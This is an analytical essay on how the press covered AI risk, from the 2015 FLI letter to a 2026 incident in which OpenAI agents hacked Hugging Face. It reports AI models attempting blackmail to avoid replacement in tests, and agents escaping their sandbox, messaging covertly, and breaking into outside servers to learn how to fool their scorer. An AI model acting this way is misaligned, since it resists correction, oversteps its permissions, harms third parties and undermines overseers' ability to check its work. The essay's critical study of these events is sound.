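The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* objects that Terminator pictures encourage three mistakes: that a dangerous AI must be conscious, that it must be evil, and that it must have a robot's body. It argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection, through which it could make money and pay or manipulate people to act for it.

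Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked the coverage within days. The writer pointed out that neither CNET nor the BBC had quoted anyone who helped write FLI's letter. He interviewed one contributor, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, who said the letter was partly meant to calm fears that the press had raised. Selman worried more about software that meets a high-level goal in a way nobody anticipated. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence.

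But Popular Science also misjudged the letter's organisers, suggesting that FLI felt no particular urgency about superintelligence. Musk then announced $10 million for research through FLI, explaining that in some scenarios "recovery of human civilization does not occur". The writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the organisation's interest. CNET and the BBC misreported the letter, but they were right that some of the people behind it feared for humanity's survival.

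### Alexander's satire

Scott Alexander, who wrote the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, had made fun of this kind of coverage in 2014 with nine short parodies in a post titled *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*.

Several of the examples are about framing. A story about terrorists seizing a state begins with action films, and a rigorous article on climate change appears under a picture from the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*. Meteorologists who predict a hurricane are called "nerds" with "giant brains", and a plague that kills everyone it infects is described as "fascinating to think about".

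In other parodies, the reporter replaces the danger with a smaller one. One reporter writes that nuclear war could destroy civilization and also put thousands of people out of work. Another moves from the threat of an asteroid to landslides, and a third introduces a decades-long depression with a late pay cheque. The last two parodies contain errors of reasoning. In one, scientists tell the public not to worry about a future level of carbon dioxide because the air hasn't reached it yet. In the other, experts find that one Russian battalion can't parachute at night and conclude that Russia won't invade Ukraine.

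Real articles had some of these habits. The BBC's report on Hawking, for instance, moved from the end of mankind to job losses. Alexander admitted, however, that the media had done "a much better job than I expected". His comparison also works only if the danger from AI is about as well established as that from plague or nuclear war, which sceptics deny. A commenter partly defended reporters, arguing that most computer scientists who studied "AI" worked on something quite different from a machine with general intelligence, so journalists who consulted them heard little about extinction.

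### Mars, Luddites and "popcorn"

In February 2015, Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most quoted joke about these fears. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

Ng's joke reflected his view that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation software had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people did. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he didn't know how anyone could usefully work on it now. FLI replied that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive. The median guess among researchers at its Puerto Rico conference was 2045, though people who attend a conference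 on AI safety may expect advanced AI sooner than their colleagues do. FLI also argued that some safety problems could take decades to solve, which would be a reason to start early even if Ng was roughly right.

Ng's objection about timing applies to Bostrom's argument, but his remarks about "evil" and sentience apply only to the film version. FLI later said that Ng did care about AI safety and that the real disagreement was about dates. Ng kept using the joke, and by 2017 he was also complaining that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

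The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. They won 27% of a public vote, ahead of nine other nominees that included states limiting automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry opposed to electronic labels. In the announcement, ITIF (2016) argued that frightening the public and policymakers could reduce investment in AI, but offered no evidence that this had happened. Its president, Robert Atkinson, criticised Musk and Hawking by name but said that "of course" neither was a Luddite, and acknowledged that few people did as much as Musk to advance AI research. According to *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, an ACM Ubiquity blog post that called the awards "dumb", the previous year's winners were states that had stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

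Reports of the award introduced further errors. Blum's *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future* defended Musk but said he was nominated for signing a letter against "killer robots", though ITIF (2015) had listed campaigners against those weapons as a separate nominee. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Innovation Group Nominates Elon Musk for ‘2015 Luddite of The Year Award’* said he had pledged $1 billion to stop the spread of "autonomous robots".

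In July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization. Soon afterwards, a viewer of a Facebook broadcast asked Zuckerberg about Musk's fears. Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic and that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Musk tweeted that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". Samuelson (2017) opened with "Popcorn, please" in her report on the exchange, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

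In these remarks, neither man addressed the other's reasons. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) quotes a better argument that Musk had made elsewhere. In Musk's example, an investment fund tells an AI to maximize the value of its portfolio, and the AI buys defence stocks and starts a war. The AI does harm while pursuing exactly the goal its owners gave it. Vanian introduced the example as a case of AI "used unethically", which presents a failure of alignment as misuse.

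### What the attention bought

Musk's $10 million paid for research grants that FLI administered. The letter's fame also helped FLI. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage of the letter in more than a dozen outlets, and the letter eventually gathered over 11,000 signatures.

In the same year Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Fear of AI was probably one of his reasons, since he had been voicing it in public for more than a year. Altman, another co-founder, had also written about the danger. In his later lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk described it as a response to Google that would build safe and open AI, according to CDR.cz's *Elon Musk neuspěl u soudu proti OpenAI*. This is Musk's side of the story, given after the founders had fallen out.

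The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't settle how much fear of AI had mattered. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The jury found only that he had sued too late. The judge had also made clear that she didn't want a debate about AI's dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

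### Whether fame helped

The money is the best evidence that celebrities helped. Researchers also began to discuss the subject more openly. In December 2015 the NIPS machine-learning conference, a leading one in the field, hosted a symposium that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organise. The symposium included a panel on when general AI might arrive, and its speakers included LeCun, Ng and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Celebrities may deserve little of the credit for this openness, since the Puerto Rico conference and the researchers who signed the letter could have had the same effect. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter that month, it credited ten AI researchers and company founders, but not Musk or Hawking.

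Celebrities also made the argument easier to dismiss. Popular Science complained that journalists kept quoting two men who weren't AI researchers, and Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor, said that attempts to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers" had failed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was among the letter's leading signatories, but readers could easily conclude that only outsiders were worried. Musk's language also encouraged the Terminator pictures. Inquirer's *Mark Zuckerberg shuts down AI naysayers* reports him saying in 2017 that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

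Some critics suspected Musk of a selfish motive. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, in New Lines Magazine, discussed the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development and suggested that such warnings kept Musk in the news. It cited a study in which 12% of British articles about AI mentioned him, but acknowledged that he might also believe what he said.

On this evidence, celebrities did more for research funding than for public understanding. The harm to understanding is harder to measure, because we can't tell from a misleading headline what its readers came to believe. OpenAI complicates the judgement further, because fear of AI may have helped to create the company, which then released ChatGPT and sped up the development of AI. ITIF would presumably welcome that result, but MIRI wants development halted.

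## Stories of machines rebelling, and what had happened

The warnings of 2014 and 2015 were about future machines, even when the press illustrated them with a Terminator. From 2017 the press also ran stories in which existing machines had attacked people or escaped their makers' control. Facebook's negotiating chatbots did neither, and the US Air Force never tested a drone that killed its operator. Anthropic's Claude did attempt blackmail, but only in a test set at a fictional company. OpenAI's agents did break into another company's servers.

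### Facebook's chatbots, 2017

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes how researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech taught chatbots to negotiate in English over items such as books, hats and balls. The chatbots first learned to imitate a large collection of negotiations between people, giving the reply a person would most probably have given. The researchers found that the chatbots bargained much better when trained to pursue a goal instead of only imitating people.

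According to *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026), this kind of training also explains why the chatbots' English drifted. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that help it reach its goal. The chatbots gained nothing by using normal English with each other, so they developed a shorthand. One would write "i i can i i i everything else", meaning roughly that it wanted three items and the other could have the rest.

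The researchers wanted chatbots that could bargain with people. People wouldn't understand the shorthand, so the researchers changed the training and carried on. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," one of them told the magazine Fast Company, according to Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021). In their paper's conclusion, they mentioned the problem only as future work, hoping to make the chatbots' sentences more varied "without diverging from human language".

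At the end of July 2017 the press published alarming reports about Facebook's chatbots. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected others, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI" and "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins". Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), an exasperated correction published on 1 August, noted that The Sun had asked whether machines were taking over and that Australia's Seven News had spoken of an "artificial intelligence emergency".

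The timing helped the story, because Musk had called Zuckerberg's understanding of AI limited only days earlier, and Zuckerberg's own laboratory now seemed to have proved Musk right. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* began with Musk's remark, then reported that Facebook had shut the system down because "things got out of hand".

The chatbots had drifted away from English, and the researchers had put a stop to it. Reporters added the idea that the researchers had acted out of fear. Readers would have had little reason to share that fear if they had known that the chatbots were using their "secret language" to talk about hats and balls.

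Corrections came quickly. Sneha (2017), at the Indian fact-checking site Boom, explained on 3 August that the researchers had reprogrammed the chatbots, not shut down the project. Snopes and CNBC also challenged the story, and The Independent toned down its article, according to Towards Data Science's *The truth behind Facebook AI inventing a new language*. But the false version was still circulating on social media in 2021, when Misbar pointed out that the events were four years old and that the "robots" were computer programs without bodies.

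A similar story appeared in early 2026 about Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) may post. Some posts seemed to call for private channels that people couldn't read. One website reported that the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity, and Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", a point at which AI advances beyond human control. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 chatbots, told Kahn that he felt he was watching "that same movie play out over and over again".

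Kahn thinks the two cases have different causes. Facebook's chatbots developed a shorthand because it worked. The models on Moltbook had finished training and were probably writing what a bot on such a site might be expected to write, based on science fiction and ordinary internet conversations. Their training text no doubt included the coverage of Facebook's chatbots, which Batra called "an echo of an echo of an echo". Some of the evidence was also false. A researcher who looked into the most widely shared screenshots linked two to people marketing messaging apps for AI and found that a third showed a post that didn't exist.

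### The Air Force drone, 2023

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air and space warfare at its London headquarters, with about 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke there. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), the society's write-up of the event, covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" (recorded in mjd.id.au's *AI’ll be back*, 2023).

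The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage of the write-up that caused the trouble. It said Hamilton had described "one simulated test" of a drone assigned to find and destroy missile sites. A human operator gave final approval for each strike. Training had taught the AI to prefer destroying the sites, so it came to treat refusals as interference with its mission and "attacked the operator in the simulation".

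The story closely resembles the paperclip example, with destroyed missile sites in place of paperclips. A real test with this result would have been important evidence, because it would have shown training producing behaviour that Bostrom and others had only reasoned about.

Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* presented the story as a real test. Its headline said that an AI drone had attacked its operator "to achieve mission", and didn't mention a simulation. DP Tribune's headline did mention one, but said that the drone "kills operator before being told it is bad". Nobody had been hurt, even in the original write-up.

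By 2 June Hamilton had contacted the society to say that he "misspoke", Aviacionline reported. According to the society's update, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces, he had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

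Hamilton and the society bear most of the blame for this error. Reporters had invented Facebook's panic, but here they repeated a respected professional body's account of a talk by the officer in charge of testing. The society had also supplied the reference to Skynet. The reporters could still have asked the Air Force before publishing.

Hamilton's correction removed the evidence but left the argument as strong as it had been before he spoke. A thought experiment can show that a badly chosen reward would make an attack on the operator worthwhile, but not that engineers would choose such a reward or that a drone trained on it would find this way to increase its reward. Willison added a correction to his post, and Aviacionline reported the clarification under the subheading "It was all a misunderstanding…let's hope".

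### The blackmail tests, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety test results. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the passage that attracted the press. Testers gave Claude invented emails which implied that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

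In June Anthropic extended the tests to 16 models from several developers, according to its summary, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model pursued a harmless business goal for a hypothetical company and could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. The researchers then either threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction so that the model's goal no longer fitted it. Models from every developer took harmful actions in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

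VentureBeat reported that leading models attempted blackmail in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goal. Its headline gave a blackmail rate of up to 96% "against executives", but the executives were fictional. The 96% figure is the share of runs of a particular scenario in which a model attempted blackmail, not the chance that an office assistant built on the same model would blackmail its employer.

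TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) described the experiments in its opening lines as "stress tests in simulated corporate environments". VentureBeat also made clear it was reporting on a study, but used stronger language, writing that the models "deliberately chose" to do harm. The researchers had encouraged such language. Benjamin Wright, a co-author of the study, told VentureBeat that the models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals".

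Later retellings left out the test setting. In The Week's *Rogue AI: a step closer to doomsday?*, a British press round-up from the summer of 2026, a summary of an Observer column mentions that leading models have "attempted blackmail" but not that the victims were invented. A reader could easily think that a real engineer had received a threatening email.

The contrived setting is a serious objection to treating the results as a forecast. Real companies rarely give a software assistant proof of an affair just before replacing it, and a model at work usually has other options, such as raising objections with its managers. The emails about the affair had no obvious purpose except to make blackmail possible. A model trained on human stories might have continued the plot its testers had set up, without having any lasting goal of staying in service.

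Anthropic said it ran the tests to find risky behaviour "before [it causes] real harm". This partly justifies restricting the models' choices, because if a model always has a harmless option, testers don't learn what it does without one. Car makers run crash tests for a similar reason, and nobody uses those tests to estimate how often drivers crash. The results are good evidence that safety training hadn't given these models a firm rule against blackmail, but poor evidence of how often a model would attempt it at work.

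### The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and they had found a way out.

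Many of the headlines could have come from the earlier stories. *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* (Cluley, 2026) quotes the headline "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". *Rogue AI: Have we lost control?* (The Week US, 2026) says OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". According to the computer scientist Cal Newport, the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us".

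Much of the dispute over the coverage concerned the word "rogue". Scientific American published two articles on 22 July. In *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Cameron (2026) wrote that the agent "ran amok". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, by Stokel-Walker (2026), the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward rejected both descriptions, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it implied malicious goals.

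Experts quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) disagreed in a similar way. One stressed that people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Another, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University, stressed that the AI had carried out the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both can be right, because people can be responsible for a system they don't fully control. Newport went further and argued that nothing had gone rogue. He wrote that the test measured breaking into computers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

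Later findings support Newport's point about sloppiness. OpenAI missed several signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the findings count against the idea that the agents simply did what they were told. OpenAI's summary of its August report described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The report traced the behaviour back to May and treated it as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

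### What the agents were after

At first OpenAI said that the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions". Most of the press repeated this explanation, which was reasonable because OpenAI had the records. A Guardian article, reproduced in SoylentNews' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents are a Wake-up Call*, said the agents weren't "evil Terminators" but had decided to "steal the answers" because cheating was easier. Fortune (2026) said on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only looking for answers to its test.

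On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave, and the third works for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

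Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the required way. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out another way to produce the expected answers. But, judging by their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had reached the answer improperly. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by simply handing in their answers.

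After the investigators published this result, CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) still cited finding the answers as an example of what the agents wanted.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | To obtain the test's solutions |
| The Guardian, in SoylentNews | Late July | To steal the answers, because this was easier than solving the task |
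| Fortune | 29 July | To find answers, without knowing that this was hacking |
| Wijk and colleagues | 26 August | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so as to fool it |
| CBS News | September | To cheat, for example by finding the answers on another company's server |

The motive matters for how worried people should be. An agent whose only goal is to steal answers can stop once it has them. Studying how to deceive whoever checks its work is closer to what alignment researchers fear, because it weakens people's ability to notice when something has gone wrong. In this respect "steal the answers" made the incident sound milder than it was. But the motive was also much narrower than "a mind of its own" suggests. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed tampering with their records were trying to trick the scorer, not people, and the investigators found no plan to overthrow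 anyone.

Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking has held up worst. It relied on an early account from Hugging Face, whose staff could see what the intruder did but much less of its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they expected it to help the others.

The investigators acknowledged weaknesses in their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

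In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) uses that last limit to argue that readers should treat the conclusions with caution. He also lists some of the wilder reactions, including a commentator who saw evidence of "a whole emergent AI society" and a widely cited blog post that described successive "civilizations" of agents. Higgins is right that such language goes beyond what anyone had established. But his claim that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do" fits the evidence badly. A researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents.

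Other critics thought that talk of rogue machines distracted from OpenAI's conduct. Gebru complained that the press was discussing "'rogue' models and such, not what OpenAI just did", according to The National (2026). The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, wrote that OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement", because it presented a containment failure as proof of the models' power. She also feared that lawmakers would respond with emergency switches for machines instead of the rules she thought companies needed, such as independent audits and liability for harm to others.

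Two members of Congress cited the intrusion when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that same week. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, however, that their draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies could have read about the intrusion. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, also cited it in interviews to support his warnings.

### Whether the earlier alarms did damage

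People who have heard several false stories about rebellious machines might reasonably doubt the next one. At least one earlier alarm fed doubts about the Hugging Face affair. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He traced the pattern to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. He thinks investors take such warnings as a sign that the technology is powerful. Wilkins (2026) repeated the argument in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* and described the announcement as "scare tactics to manipulate public opinion".

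This sales-pitch claim may explain how OpenAI chose its words, but it doesn't explain the intrusion, which Hugging Face had detected, disclosed and reported to the authorities before OpenAI came forward. Thickstun accepted that the models were good at finding security flaws, and Klonick said she wasn't accusing OpenAI of staging anything. The GPT-2 warning also differed from the stories about Facebook and the drone, because it came from a company and concerned people who might misuse a model, not a model that had escaped.

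Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes some of the disbelief. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted about the incident on Bluesky and received many hostile replies, which he sorted into three arguments: that the attack was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, and that the models were only reproducing stories from their training data. None of these arguments depends on the chatbots or the drone. However, a columnist's selection of angry replies is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and people don't always know why they distrust a story.

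The earlier stories may even have made the intrusion easier to believe. The Associated Press called it a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned about AI, and the British edition of The Week mentioned the blackmail tests as a sign that such behaviour was "nothing new". These reactions don't establish whether the earlier stories made readers more or less likely to believe news of the intrusion. To find out, researchers would have to compare how readers who remembered the false stories judged the same report with how other readers did.

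The press readily covered the intrusion once OpenAI came forward. Hindustan Times claimed that "no one really cared" about Hugging Face's first announcement, but at that point nobody had named the company behind the models. Reporters had trouble finding language that set this event apart from earlier ones. Defence Connect used "rogue" in 2023 for a drone that didn't exist, and Forlini (2026) used the same word in the headline *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* for an attack that two technical reports had just documented.

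## The pause letter, the Time essay and the extinction statement of 2023

When the Air Force drone story appeared in late May 2023, the press had already been covering the possibility of AI catastrophe for two months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Three documents followed within ten weeks: an open letter asking for a six-month pause, an essay in Time magazine asking for an indefinite halt, and a one-sentence statement about extinction. The people behind the documents disagreed about how bad the danger was and what to do about it, but critics often treated them as one campaign.

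### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules. Companies could keep selling their existing products and continue most other research, because the letter ruled out "a pause on AI development in general". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output and legal liability for harm.

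The institute's 2015 letter had recommended more research. The pause letter described an "out-of-control race" and asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It listed this concern alongside propaganda and job losses, gave no probability for it and didn't mention extinction.

Fortune (2023) named Musk and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in its headline on the day the letter came out. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec that Yoshua Bengio had founded, named him in its headline, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio was the more informative choice because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with him, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories learned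 of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter had about 1,100 signatures at first and eventually more than 31,000, but some of the early ones were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing Vice, reported that LeCun and Xi Jinping, the president of China, hadn't signed. The Future of Life Institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before the institute was ready to check them. It then tightened its checks. The mistake was embarrassing because the letter's authority depended heavily on who had signed. LeCun's name would have looked plausible, since he had signed the 2015 letter.

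### The researchers in the first footnote

The letter began by claiming that extensive research had shown AI with "human-competitive intelligence" to be a serious danger to society and humanity. A footnote listed twelve works, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. The paper compares language models to parrots because the models produce likely sequences of words without understanding them.

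Gebru wrote of the pause letter that "they basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", as NDTV reported. Bender called the letter a "hot mess" and said it was "just dripping with AI hype". In her view, the risks came from concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression and damage to the information people rely on, and had never come from AI being too powerful.

The complaint is about half right. The paper describes risks to society, so it supports part of the sentence. But it rejects the premise that these programs have anything like human intelligence, and a reader who trusted the footnote would have assumed the opposite.

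Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that researchers could measure this by the amount of computation in a training run and set a limit on it, but the letter hadn't proposed one. Mitchell also argued that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, which gave "Musk-backed" in the headline some basis even though Musk hadn't written the letter.

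*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a joint reply published by DAIR on 31 March, argued that harm follows from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. Fox Business put the word "fearmongering" in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer reported that the researchers also acknowledged some of the measures in the letter, though the dispute mostly obscured this agreement.

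Sarah Myers West stated the distraction claim most directly, writing in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training* that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Several of the letter's proposals, such as audits and liability, would also apply to present harms, but the letter could still have led reporters to write about something else. Neither side offered any measurement of the letter's effect on public attention.

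### What Yudkowsky proposed in Time

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter, and in an essay that TIME published on 29 March he wrote that it asked for "too little to solve" the problem. He thought that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. People could in principle survive building one, he wrote, but only with scientific insights they didn't yet have. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He added that they couldn't learn by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious mistake.

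He therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would close the biggest clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training AI, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the limit as programmers found ways to train systems with less computing power. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

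The next passage made headlines because Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction from AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

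### What reporters made of the air strikes

Business Insider emphasised the Time essay's call to "shut it all down". The trade publication Data Center Dynamics chose the line that concerned its readers, in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Both were faithful to the essay. Others changed what it said, including Futurism, Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* and Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

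| Outlet | Its version | Yudkowsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Vice | The world should "threaten to nuke countries" that won't stop AI research | Nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs |
| Vice | The world should shut down "all its AI research" | The world should stop large training runs and limit the computing power for others |
| Futurism | AI must be shut down "by any means necessary" | Countries should agree on a ban, and be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks it |
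| Techdirt | "data centers should be bombed" | Air strikes are for a "rogue" data centre in a country outside the agreement |

A report that Yudkowsky called for air strikes is accurate if it includes the condition. Vice's headline has some support in the essay, because he ranked preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war and thought that developing such an AI would cause extinction. But he didn't ask anyone to threaten a nuclear attack. On 31 March he explained that the nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose data centre had been bombed, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

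Yudkowsky overestimated the clarity of his writing when he said that anyone whom others hadn't already misled would understand him. "Some risk of nuclear exchange" doesn't specify who would fire first, and a hurried reader could easily get it wrong. Vice's reporter had less excuse for writing that Yudkowsky believed in actions that "would inevitably cause a wider war", since that prediction was the reporter's own. Vice did quote the disputed passages at length, so its readers could check.

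Vice raised a good objection to the plan. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and are developing AI, and either would probably go to war if a data centre on its soil were bombed. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, a discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that Israel had destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another pointed out that neither country had nuclear weapons.

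The same commenters also argued over a more sympathetic description of the proposal as an international treaty "with teeth". One objected that a treaty binds only the countries that sign it, so bombing a country that hasn't signed isn't enforcement. Yudkowsky accepted this and called such a strike extraordinary, though he thought Israel's attack on Iraq was a precedent. He didn't expect governments to adopt the plan.

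How reasonable the plan is depends mainly on the probability of doom, or p(doom). A forum user wrote that the plan made sense for somebody who, like Yudkowsky, put p(doom) above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for somebody who, like the user, put it below 20%. The chances that a strike would lead to nuclear war and that the threat alone would be enough also matter.

Techdirt accused Yudkowsky of "explicitly advocating violent solutions", a charge he had already answered on 30 March. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, but that supporters of taxes aren't usually said to be calling for violence, because people distinguish lawful from unlawful force. The distinction matters because a reader told only that he wanted violence might imagine private attacks on laboratories, which he hadn't proposed. His comparison with ordinary law applies less well to a country that never accepted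 the ban.

Vice also brought up Roko's basilisk, calling Yudkowsky's response to it his "previous claim to fame", and repeated the common but mistaken claim that the AI in it would torture everyone who hadn't helped to create it. The basilisk episode had no bearing on whether countries should ban large training runs.

### Laughter at the White House

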